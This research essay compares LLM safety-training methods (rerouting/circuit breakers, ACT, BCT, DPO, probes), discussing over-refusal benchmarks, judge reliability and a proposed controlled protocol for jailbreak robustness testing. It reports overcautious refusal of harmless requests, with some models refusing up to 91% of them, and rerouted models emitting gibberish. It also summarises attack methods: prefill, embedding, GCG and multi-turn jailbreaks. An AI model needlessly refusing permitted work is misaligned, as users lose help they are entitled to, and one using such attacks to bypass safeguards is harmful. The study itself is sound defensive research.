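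Some newer models still refuse many harmless requests. Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* tests models on biology research prompts. Its results page lists nine models that refuse at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, and these models refuse between 3% (Grok 4.20) and 91% (Kimi K2.6) of the harmless ones.

### Matched operating points

Suppose one method gives a model that refuses 5% of harmless requests and has an attack success rate of 20%, and another gives a model that refuses 25% and has an attack success rate of 8%. The second method may be better, or it may be equally good but applied more strongly.

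Researchers can compare the two methods by training several versions with each, from mild to strong, and plotting each version's attack success rate (ASR) against its over-refusal rate. The method with the lower curve is better. Comparing the methods at a matched operating point takes less compute. Researchers adjust both methods until the resulting models refuse the same share of harmless requests, then compare their ASRs.

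Zou and colleagues matched the over-refusal rate when they compared rerouting with probes. Researchers can adjust a probe's threshold after training, so matching takes almost no effort. A fine-tuned model usually has no such threshold, so researchers have to retrain it with different loss weights or a different amount of harmless data. Zou and colleagues did not do this for R2D2, their adversarially trained baseline.

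In that case the lack of matching does little harm. R2D2 refused 10.6% of harmless requests and had an average ASR of 31.7%, while the rerouted Mistral refused 3.4% and had an ASR of 9.8%. The rerouted model did better on both measures, so R2D2's higher ASR can't be a tradeoff for refusing fewer harmless requests. Beyer and colleagues similarly recommend comparing attacks at matched effort or matched success rate, unless one attack is better on every measure.

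When a paper reports only one version per method, readers can still make a rough check. Imagine a developer who sends each request at random to one of two models, with probability $w$ of choosing the second. If $R$ is the over-refusal rate, the mixture has

$$R_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)R_1 + wR_2, \qquad \text{ASR}_{\text{mix}} = (1-w)\,\text{ASR}_1 + w\,\text{ASR}_2.$$

This mixture is unsafe to deploy because an attacker who retried would soon reach the weaker model. But a training method should at least outperform it, since it only chooses randomly between existing models.

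The simplest baseline mixes the original model with one that refuses everything. In Zou and colleagues' test, the original Llama 3 refused 2.2% of harmless requests and had an attack success rate (ASR) of 38.1%. Replacing a random 4.1% of its responses with refusals would raise its over-refusal rate to 6.2%, the same as the rerouted model's, but lower its ASR only to 36.5%. The rerouted model's ASR was 3.8%, so rerouting clearly did more than make Llama 3 refuse at random.

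### WildChat and OR-Bench

Zou and colleagues counted refusals on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Rerouting raised Llama 3's refusals from 11 (2.2%) to 31 (6.2%). It raised Mistral's from 10 to 17, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused 103 (20.6%), which Zou and colleagues cite to argue that rerouting's increase is modest.

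In *Breaking Circuit Breakers* (2024), Confirm Labs tested the released circuit breaker on OR-Bench instead. The refusal rate rose from 4% for the original Llama 3 to 38.5%. The side effect of rerouting looks serious on OR-Bench but minor on the other test, although both use harmless requests.

The two sets contain very different requests. WildChat consists of requests people made to a chatbot, and most of them are far from the line between acceptable and harmful. Models can also decline ordinary requests for reasons unrelated to danger, such as copyright, so a high refusal rate on WildChat is hard to interpret.

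Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench from harmless prompts that a cautious model might still refuse. They had Mixtral, an open-weight model with few safety restrictions, write 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories and rewrite each one as five harmless prompts. Three other models then voted on whether each rewritten prompt was safe, which left 80,000 prompts. A harder subset consists of the roughly 1,000 prompts that at least three of the largest or newest models refused.

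The two results for circuit breakers needn't conflict. If a share $b$ of WildChat requests resembles OR-Bench and rerouting doesn't affect the rest, the WildChat refusal rate should rise by $b$ times the OR-Bench increase. The refusal rate rose by 4.0 points on WildChat and 34.5 points on OR-Bench, which gives a $b$ of about 12%. That seems high for ordinary requests with the toxic ones removed, so some of the extra WildChat refusals probably had other causes.

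Beyer and colleagues object that OR-Bench includes requests that could serve good or bad purposes. In one, the user asks how to write an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to understand the warning signs. Many of these requests use the same framing as common jailbreaks, and answering them may violate a developer's guidelines. On this view, a careful developer would want some of the refusals counted in the 38.5%.

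Cui and colleagues estimate that only about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their vote are toxic. They assume that 10% of the prompts were toxic before the vote and that the vote accepts 16% of toxic prompts and 96% of safe ones, so out of 1,000 prompts it accepts 16 toxic and 864 safe. Errors this rare can't explain a rise of 34.5 points. But the estimate relies on experts who applied Cui and colleagues' guidelines, and Beyer and colleagues object that developers draw the line between toxic and safe prompts in different places.

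Even if refusing more borderline requests is acceptable, it matters when comparing training methods. The original Llama 3 answered 96% of these prompts, so rerouting made the model refuse far more often. An output-supervised model could lower its ASR in the same way, and a fair comparison would allow it to. A blanket-refusal mixture that refuses 38.5% of OR-Bench prompts has an ASR of 24.4%, still far above rerouting's 3.8%. Rerouting therefore passes the minimum standard on both test sets, but the standard is much stricter on OR-Bench.

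On a third test set, WildJailbreak, the released circuit breaker also appears to refuse many more harmless requests than the original Llama 3. But the version that Yousefpour and colleagues trained themselves answered almost as many of them as the original, so the increase in refusals seems to depend heavily on the data and settings.

| Test set | Harmless requests | Main problem for comparing safety training |
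|---|---|---|
| WildChat sample | 500 real requests | Few are close to the line |
| XSTest | 250 written by hand | Small, and easy for newer models |
| OR-Bench | 80,000 rewritten by a model | Some are ambiguous |
| OR-Bench, hard set | About 1,000 that several models refused | The selection exaggerates refusal rates |

The choice of subset can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. Cui and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B refused 69.3% of the hard OR-Bench set, but Confirm Labs found that it refused only 4% of prompts from the full set. OR-Bench scores are hard to compare when papers don't name the subset.

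XSTest has another problem as a test of circuit breakers. Zou and colleagues trained on it, so a low refusal rate there doesn't show how the model would treat a new harmless question that sounds alarming.

Beyer and colleagues suggest extending XSTest or using the harmless part of CoCoNot, a newer benchmark with 1,306 similar examples. They point out that over-refusal tests need only one reply per request and no attack search, so even small teams can run them on a large sample.

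### Nonsense that counts as an answer

The simplest way to count refusals is to search replies for phrases like "I cannot help". Cui and colleagues did this for all 80,000 prompts and also used GPT-4 to score the hard set. On samples, the two methods differed by only 2.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1.2% for Llama 3 70B. Those models generally refuse in clear sentences, so we can infer little from this agreement about a model that gives incoherent replies instead.

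Suppose a rerouted model receives 100 harmless requests and gives 80 useful answers, 5 polite refusals and 15 responses of repeated words. A search for refusal phrases would give an over-refusal rate of 5%, even though 20 requests got no useful answer. An output-supervised model that politely refused all 20 would have a rate of 20%. The phrase search therefore favours hidden-state methods that produce incoherent text.

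The same rule can lower those methods' scores on harmful requests. Stanford AIMS Lab's version of *OR-Bench*, which uses 150 harmless and 150 harmful prompts per model, scores a reply to a harmless prompt as good if it contains no refusal phrase, and a reply to a harmful prompt as good only if it contains one. Incoherent text with no refusal phrase therefore counts as helpful when the prompt is harmless and as unsafe when the prompt is harmful. The data include the raw replies, so researchers can rescore them with a better method.

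Zou and colleagues used a phrase search for the standard models and added a perplexity check for the models with circuit breakers. The perplexity of a reply with $n$ tokens is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the text before it. If every token has a probability of 0.5, the perplexity is 2. If every token has a probability of 0.01, as in a string of unrelated words, it is 100.

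The extra check could only raise the refusal count for Zou and colleagues' own models, so it works against their method and makes the 6.2% more credible. It could still miss some failures, such as a phrase repeated for a whole page. The phrase becomes predictable after a few repetitions, so its perplexity is low, and a check that looks only for high values would pass it. The check could also flag a sensible answer with unusual wording. Running both checks on every arm, and adding one for repetition, would remove the difference in measurement.

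A judge model can recognize more kinds of refusal than a phrase search, but it also makes mistakes. In their comparison of ACT and BCT, Irpan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge and labelled some of the replies themselves. They agreed with the judge 91% of the time on harmful compliance, but only 79% of the time on refusals of harmless requests. They deliberately picked difficult cases, so the judge probably does better on typical replies. Even so, the over-refusal scores seem less reliable than the safety scores.

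A yes-or-no refusal score can't detect replies that are only partly helpful. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, 2026), the source of the biology results, reports that nine of 18 frontier models hedge but still help on prompts with both good and bad uses. Irpan and colleagues, whose scores also ignore answer quality, noticed that models trained with ACT dodged harmful requests more often than those trained with BCT, playing along with a role without giving useful information. If the ACT models also dodged harmless requests, the judge might have counted those replies as answers, which would overstate the models' helpfulness.

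### One set of results, two winners

Irpan and colleagues' results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how the rule for combining safety and helpfulness can decide the winner. The table averages the two safety tests and the two over-refusal tests. The harmonic mean combines the share of attacks that failed, $S$, with the share of harmless requests answered, $H$:

$$F = \frac{2SH}{S+H}.$$

For ACT, $S$ is 61.9 and $H$ is 88.3, so $F$ is 72.8.

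| Training | ASR | Harmless requests answered | Harmonic mean | At least 85% answered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% | 58.5 | Yes |
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% | 72.8 | Yes |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% | 83.9 | No |
| DPO | 5.8% | 73.8% | 82.7 | No |
| Older model's answers | 12.6% | 85.1% | 86.2 | Barely |

Two reasonable rules favor different methods on the same results. BCT beats ACT by 11 points on the harmonic mean, but a developer who requires the model to answer at least 85% of these harmless requests would reject BCT and accept ACT.

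The harmonic mean also sets an implicit trade-off between helpfulness and safety. A one-point gain in helpfulness raises it as much as a gain of $(S/H)^2$ points in safety, which is about 1.6 points for BCT and about 0.5 for ACT. A developer with few attackers and many ordinary users might value helpfulness much more than either figure implies.

For each method, Irpan and colleagues kept the training run with the highest harmonic mean of its HarmBench and OR-Bench scores. They acknowledge that this rule partly explains why BCT and DPO answered so many fewer harmless requests. The rule excluded some BCT settings that improved safety less but also did less damage to helpfulness. The published comparison is therefore between a strong version of BCT and a mild version of ACT.

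Output-supervised training on an older model's answers also passes the 85% rule, with a third of ACT's ASR, so the rule doesn't make ACT the best method overall. But the output-supervised method passes by only 0.05 points before rounding, and the over-refusal tests contain just 191 prompts. ACT's 88.3% has a 95% interval of 81.8% to 94.2%, so ACT might also fail the rule on a new sample.

Mixing two models to match a third's helpfulness gives a fairer comparison than a cutoff that one model barely passes. Sending 70% of requests to the untrained Gemini and 30% to the BCT model would match ACT's 88.3% of harmless requests answered, with an attack success rate of 41.9%, slightly worse than ACT's 38.1%. Sending 37% to the untrained model and 63% to the model trained on older answers would also match ACT's helpfulness, with an attack success rate of about 29%, nine points below ACT's.

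These estimates are uncertain because the over-refusal tests were small, and random mixing is a crude substitute for training a milder model. Irpan and colleagues had already trained milder BCT runs, which would allow a direct comparison. They plotted all of their Gemini runs on the selection benchmarks, where ACT rarely caused over-refusal but tended to reduce the ASR less than BCT did. Running the final tests on a BCT version that answered about 88% of harmless requests would show how much of BCT's safety advantage remains at ACT's level of helpfulness.

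## Design of a controlled comparison

Running the final tests on a milder BCT model would answer one question about Gemini 2.5 Flash. Testing whether hidden-state training is better in general requires an experiment that removes all the confounds at once. A study that matches the prompts but not the tuning, or the tuning but not the attacks, can still favour either method.

In the protocol proposed below, steps with a named source follow a published recommendation or practice. The rest, including most of the numbers, are judgement calls.

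### Models and requests

The team starts from two open-weight chat models of different families, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and runs every arm on both. At least two models are needed because the same DPO settings gave such different results on Llama 3 and Mistral. The weights must be open because, as Rando and colleagues point out, companies update proprietary models silently, so researchers can't be sure they are testing the same model twice.

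All arms use the same pool of harmful requests, with 1,000 for training, 100 for tuning and 500 for the final test. Public benchmarks can supply nearly all of the tuning and test requests. StrongREJECT has 313 requests and HarmBench has 300 text requests outside its copyright category, which makes 613 before the team removes duplicates. The team leaves out copyright following Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), who note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that some developers never trained their models to withhold existing text, so a copyright score partly measures a design choice. A model without safety training writes the training requests in the same categories. The team then deletes any that ask for the same thing as a test request, even in different words.

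For each training request, the team prepares a disguised version, the starting model's refusal of the plain version, and a harmful answer. If the starting model doesn't refuse the plain version, the request isn't useful for BCT or ACT, so the team drops it from every arm. The pool also includes 1,000 harmless prompts, half of which sound alarming, paired with the starting model's answers.

### The arms and what each pair can show

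The comparison has ten arms. Nine are the untouched model, refusal fine-tuning, training on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, preference optimization, rerouting, ACT, BCT, ACT and BCT combined, and a probe trained on the same data. ACT also needs a second version, the tenth arm, which supervises the tokens of a refusal appended to both prompts.

| Arms compared | What differs | What a gap would show |
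|---|---|---|
| Refusal fine-tuning and the untouched model | Extra safety training | How much new text achieves with an ordinary loss |
| Midway refusals and refusal fine-tuning | Where the refusal starts | Whether practice at stopping partway helps |
| BCT and refusal fine-tuning | Who wrote the refusals | The effect of the answers' source |
| BCT and ACT on the refusal's tokens | Only the loss | The effect of the training signal |
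| Preference optimization and rerouting | The loss, and how it pairs the texts | The effect of the training signal, approximately |
| Rerouting and the probe | Whether training changes the model | Whether changing the weights is worthwhile |
| ACT with BCT, and the better of the two alone | A second loss | Whether the two signals add protection |

Because the pool keeps only requests that the starting model refuses, BCT here amounts to refusal fine-tuning on the model's own refusals. The refusal arm pairs the same prompts with refusals from one outside source, so only the answers differ.

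Only the comparison of BCT with the second version of ACT isolates the effect of the training signal, because both use the same prompts, refusal and supervised answer tokens. Preference optimization and rerouting come close, but preference optimization compares a harmful answer with a refusal, while rerouting handles them in separate loss terms.

Both pairs also need the same trainable weights. Shah and colleagues used identical prompts for ACT and BCT, but in the jailbreak experiment on Qwen3-1.7B they used trainable matrices of rank 8 for ACT and rank 64 for BCT, so BCT had eight times as many trainable parameters.

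All the trained arms use the same loss on harmless prompts, which trains the model to repeat its original answers. The original version of rerouting instead preserves the model's activations on these prompts, so a team comparing complete training methods would restore that loss term.

The shared harmless loss also solves a problem in the one preference arm that Shah and colleagues ran. They trained Qwen3-8B against prompt injection with SecAlign, a defence based on DPO, on the same 500 attack pairs as ACT and BCT. DPO needs a better and a worse reply to each prompt, and a harmless prompt has no worse reply, so they left out the harmless data. They also kept the settings from the SecAlign paper, which were developed for models without long reasoning. Static attacks succeeded 21% to 57% of the time on the three benchmarks, against at most 4% for ACT and BCT. Shah and colleagues say they didn't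 expect the method to transfer well, so these results alone are not good evidence that preference optimization is a poor defence.

### Tuning and selection

Each trained arm gets 20 settings per starting model, drawn at random from ranges that the team publishes beforehand. The ranges cover weak and strong versions of each loss and, for the combined arm, the relative weight of the two losses, which Irpan and colleagues held fixed. The arms get the same number of settings rather than the same compute because the protocol is meant to test the training signal.

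The team also fixes the selection rule in advance. It considers only settings that reduce the share of harmless requests answered by at most three percentage points and MMLU accuracy by at most one point, and keeps the one with the lowest attack success rate on the tuning requests. If no setting of a method qualifies, the team reports that as the method's result.

Shah and colleagues used a simpler rule for both ACT and BCT. They held back ten of the training requests and kept the checkpoint with the lowest loss on them. But ACT's loss is a distance between activations and BCT's is a log probability, and neither measures how often attacks succeed. The rule could therefore stop one method near its safest point and the other well short of its own.

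Beyer and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include a small development set for quick experiments and a full set for headline claims. Here, the 100 tuning requests serve as the development set. Nobody runs the 500 test requests until the team has chosen every setting and published the analysis code.

### The attackers

People who did not design any of the methods should run the attacks. Zou and colleagues had no reason to suspect that their own embedding attack was too weak, and outsiders raised its success rate on the circuit breakers to 100%. The attacking team should receive the models under code letters to hide the methods' names, though the team will still be able to identify a method if its model answers in gibberish.

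The attackers train a new attacker for each model, as Shah and colleagues did. In their prompt injection experiment, every attacker had the same budget of about 19,200 attempts, which they set at the point where it stopped improving against the undefended model. A defended model may take longer to break, so a budget that is enough for the undefended one could end the search too soon. The attackers should find out which arm takes longest and give every arm that budget. In the final test, the trained attacker makes 40 attempts on each request and doesn't stop when the judge flags a reply, because a person may later reject the flag.

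Schwinn and colleagues describe two checks from research on image classifiers for detecting a faulty attack. An attack with a larger budget should do better, and an attack with no limits should always succeed. The first check is easy to apply to language models. The attackers plot success against the number of attempts for each arm, and a curve that is still rising at the end means the budget was too small. The second is harder to apply because even unlimited text attacks often fail on language models without a lot of manual work. The attackers can use an embedding attack instead. If it breaks nine arms and fails on the tenth, they should look for a bug before concluding that the tenth is robust.

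The tuning requests use two kinds of static attack, rewritten requests and human-written templates. The final test adds four attacks not used in tuning: the trained attacker, conversations over several messages, translated requests and prefill attacks. Prefill results need a separate column because midway refusals and rerouting both train on harmful answers, which resemble prefill attacks, while ordinary ACT's training data contains nothing similar.

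The main measure is the attacker's result with 40 attempts, because an average over all the attacks would depend on how many of each kind the team happened to include. With either measure, the ranking holds for these attacks and gives only some evidence about others.

### Labels and the over-refusal curve

Two judge models classify every reply as a harmful answer, a refusal, incoherent text or a harmless answer. For each arm, people then label 100 replies that the judges flagged as harmful and 300 that they did not flag, without knowing which arm produced them. These labels are used to estimate the judges' error rates on that arm and correct its score.

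The sample of passed replies is larger because missed harm matters most in the safest arms. If people read 100 passed replies and find nothing harmful, the true share of harmful replies could still be about 3%, as high as the attack success rate in the best published results. After 300 clean replies, the upper limit is about 1%.

To measure over-refusal, the team uses the 1,306 harmless prompts in CoCoNot, which no arm trains on. If a model answers 90% of them, the confidence interval is about 1.6 points either way, compared with more than four for the 191 prompts that Irpan and colleagues used. Only useful answers count, so refusals and output that just repeats words are both failures.

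For each method, the team plots attack success against the share of harmless requests answered for all 20 tuning runs, and marks the run that the selection rule chose. This curve requires no extra training because the tuning runs already range from mild to strong. The final tests then confirm the chosen point. A reader who tolerates more refusals than the rule allows can see from the curve whether the ranking of methods would change.

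### How many prompts

Beyer and colleagues calculated a 95% interval of 41.7% to 58.3% for 75 successes on 150 prompts, so two methods could differ by ten points and still have overlapping intervals.

The number of prompts needed depends on the gap that the team wants to detect. For two arms with true attack success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, tested on separate sets of $n$ prompts each,

$$n = (z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

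$z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% risk of reporting a gap when none exists, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives $7.85 \times 0.1375 / 0.0025$, or about 430 prompts per arm. The 320 HarmBench prompts that Yousefpour and colleagues used would give about a two in three chance of detecting that gap.

Testing every arm on the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question, which cancels out the difficulty that questions pose for both. The numerator of the sample-size formula then shrinks by $2\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two arms' results. At a correlation of 0.5, which Miller uses for illustration, about 230 prompts are enough to tell 10% from 5%.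 If the two methods fail on unrelated requests, pairing doesn't reduce the number, and the correlation isn't known in advance for losses as different as these. The 500 test requests are enough to tell 10% from 5% even if the results are uncorrelated. They would not reliably separate 8% from 5%, which takes more than 1,000 prompts without pairing.

Ten disguised versions of one request carry less information than ten independent prompts, because a model that resists one version will tend to resist the others. If results within a request have a correlation of 0.3, then 1,000 prompts made by disguising each of 100 requests in ten ways carry about as much information as 270 independent prompts. Miller found that accounting for this kind of correlation tripled the standard error on one reading test whose questions come in groups. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language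 Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases. The protocol does the same with requests and their disguised versions.

Sampling several replies to each prompt also reduces noise. In one of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one cuts the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. He advises against always taking the most probable token to remove randomness, since that changes the behaviour under study.

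Ten arms make 45 pairs. With a 5% risk of a false alarm per pair, about two pairs would look significant even if all ten arms were equally good. The team therefore names its main comparisons beforehand: the two pairs that test the training signal, and rerouting versus midway refusals. It labels the rest exploratory.

The design also defines a tie in advance: two arms tie if the whole interval for their difference lies within three points of zero. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes such bounds before the experiment, and it runs a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. For the null test in this comparison, the attackers run their full procedure twice on one refusal-trained model, under a different code letter each time, so any gap between the two runs is noise.

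### Why more prompts can't replace more seeds

A training seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples and the starting values of the trainable matrices, so two runs that differ only in the seed produce different models. Testing one of these models on more prompts gives a more precise score for that model, but shows little about how a model trained with another seed would score.

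In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how much the random seed can change safety results. They fine-tuned two small open-weight models on ordinary instruction data, which tends to weaken safety training, and ran every combination with five seeds. They then counted how many of 440 harmful requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with one billion parameters fulfilled 73% of them with one seed and 82% with another.

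Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of nine points suggests a standard deviation of roughly four. With $S$ seeds, $n$ prompts and a seed-to-seed standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard error of a method's average attack success rate is about

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{S} + \frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If $p$ is 10% and $\sigma$ is four points, one seed and 430 prompts give a standard error of 4.3 points. Using ten times as many prompts reduces it only to 4.0, because the first term doesn't change. Using five seeds with the original 430 prompts reduces it to 2.3.

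Four points is probably too high for safety training, because it comes from the worst case that Fraser and colleagues found, and a rate near 78% has more room to vary than one near 5%. *DACE* (2026), which trains a model and its attacker against each other, provides a milder example. The researchers trained their method and an earlier one, MAGIC, with three seeds each on Qwen 2.5 7B. The gaps on the core safety measures were one to two orders of magnitude larger than the spread between seeds, but the researchers describe any ranking of the two methods on answering harmless requests and following instructions as noise. A single run would still have produced a ranking, and apart from this check, all their tables report single runs.

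The protocol uses five seeds per trained arm. If the standard deviation across seeds is 2.5 points, five seeds are enough to detect a five-point gap about 80% of the time. If it is four points, the team needs about ten seeds per arm for the same power. The team can't estimate the standard deviation until it has run the first five seeds, so it should decide beforehand how large a value would lead it to add more. A claim that one finished model is safer than another needs no extra seeds, since it concerns only those two models.

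### Implementation choices

Even with all of this fixed, ordinary choices about how to run an attack can change its score as much as switching training methods can. Beyer and colleagues found the eight-point gap between two chat formats in a wider test of GCG, the search attack used in R2D2's training. They ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B on 100 HarmBench prompts, varying one detail at a time.

| Set-up | Attack success rate |
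|---|---|
| Reference: Meta's chat format, strict filter, 16-bit weights | 77% |
| Default chat format of a popular software library | 85% |
| Looser filter on candidate prompts | 78% |
| Unusual characters allowed in prompts | 73% |
| Weights compressed to 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | 47% |

The filter removes candidate prompts that no user could produce by typing. Meta's format includes a system message, the hidden instruction that precedes a conversation. Among the versions that kept it, success ranged from 71% to 85%. With only 100 prompts, gaps of a few points could be chance, but the 14-point range probably isn't. On an older Llama model, failing to account for one invisible space token at the start of the reply cut the success rate after 250 search steps from 91% to 63%.

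If the team tests all its arms with the same code, most of these effects, but not all, will apply equally to every arm. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) gives the example of a model whose adversarial training always used one system message. Such a model may look robust and overcautious with that message but be neither with another. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) found that small changes in the wording of attack prompts significantly changed the success rate on models aligned with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning from human feedback. The team should therefore run the final tests in two configurations that differ in system message and prompt wording, and treat a ranking that reverses between them as unsettled.

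### What existing tools supply

HarmBench provides requests, a set of attacks and a judge. *AdversariaLLM* adds much of what else the protocol needs. It includes 12 attacks, 13 judges and two over-refusal sets (XSTest and the hard subset of OR-Bench). It can sample many replies per prompt, and it counts queries, time and computing operations separately for finding an attack prompt and for sampling replies to it. According to the comparison table in *AdversariaLLM*, HarmBench has no over-refusal tests, embedding attacks or budget tracking.

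*AdversariaLLM* also fixes errors that would add noise to every arm. When researchers generate replies in batches to save time, the replies can differ from those generated one at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, batched replies matched the one-at-a-time replies in 19% of cases with the standard code and 71% with *AdversariaLLM*.

It assumes that the defence is built into the model, so the probe arm needs extra code. The attacker that retrains against each model, the shared training pool and the human labels would also be new. The Python library *evalci* (2026) handles paired questions and repeated answers in the analysis.

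### What each outcome would support

Some of the possible results would support a much narrower claim than researchers would like to make. In the table, "better" means that the trained attacker succeeds less often when the compared models answer the same share of harmless requests.

| Outcome | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| Rerouting beats the untouched model but no output-supervised arm | Extra safety training helps; rerouting adds nothing to it |
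| ACT on refusal tokens beats BCT on both starting models | The activation loss is the better signal for this kind of data |
| Rerouting beats preference optimization on both starting models | The same for harmful answers, with some doubt about how each loss uses them |
| A hidden-state arm wins on one starting model only | It is a good choice for that model, with no general claim |
| A hidden-state arm wins on static attacks only | It resists known attacks better |
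| A hidden-state arm wins, mostly through incoherent replies | Attackers get less help; the model doesn't refuse more reliably |
| The over-refusal curves cross | The better method depends on how many refusals a developer accepts |
| The difference lies within three points of zero | The signals are interchangeable here, so cost can decide |
| The interval is wide and includes zero | Nothing yet; the team needs more seeds or prompts |
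| The probe matches rerouting | There is little reason to retrain the model |
| The combined loss beats both its parts | The two signals protect against different failures |

The same interpretations apply in reverse if an output-supervised arm wins. A win supports the claim that one signal is better only if it also holds in the second configuration. A result for one pair of losses is weak evidence about other losses in either family, since hidden-state losses differ considerably from one another.

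### Can academic groups afford it?

Beyer and colleagues argue for larger experiments but also present the case for small ones. Attacks on language models already take hundreds of thousands of runs per prompt, and bigger test sets would exclude groups with little hardware. Small sets also let researchers try ideas quickly, and 50 prompts are enough to detect a large effect.

The protocol takes a lot of compute, but mostly in places where a team can cut back. Eight arms involve training the model. Each needs 20 runs to test settings and five more for the final seeds, so together they need 200 training runs per starting model, or 400 in all. Rerouting takes 20 minutes per run, so an average of one hour is probably a high estimate. At that rate, the training runs would take 400 GPU-hours.

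The final test covers 46 models per family: 40 trained models, five probes and the untouched model. If each faces 20,000 attempts while the attacker trains and another 20,000 in the test, the two families produce about 3.7 million replies. At 512 tokens per reply and an assumed 2,000 tokens per second, generating them takes about 260 GPU-hours. Allowing as much again for the attacker and for the judges brings the whole experiment to about 1,200 GPU-hours, or just over six days on eight GPUs.

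This design leaves out long token searches like GCG. GCG takes 256,000 runs per request, so using it on all 46 models and 500 requests would take nearly six billion runs for each family. A team with spare compute could add it for one seed per arm.

A group with one GPU can test a single matched pair, such as preference optimization and rerouting, on one starting model. By the same arithmetic, this takes about 150 GPU-hours, or six days. It can't support a general claim, but it would be a cleaner test of rerouting than the original comparison with R2D2. The group should keep the seeds and the baseline's tuning, because even a large gap is hard to interpret without them.

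Skipping these steps also creates work for later researchers. Beyer and colleagues point out that when every paper uses its own subset of prompts and set-up, others have to retrain and retest all the baselines to make a fair comparison. A group that releases its 46 models and their replies saves others that work.

### Can the losses ever have identical data?

The design depends on giving the arms equal supervision, which is impossible for most pairs because each loss uses a different part of a harmful exchange. The exception is BCT and ACT on the refusal's tokens. The amount of information per token still differs between them, but that difference is part of what "training on hidden states" means.

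For the other pairs, the team can run the comparison twice, giving rerouting and preference optimization the same number of requests in one version and the same number of supervised tokens in the other. When tokens are matched, the arm with longer texts trains on fewer requests. If rerouting performs better in both versions, the mismatch in data is an unlikely explanation. If the better method changes, the gap came at least partly from how much text each loss could use. That result would still help someone choose a recipe, but the team could not credit the gap to the training signal.
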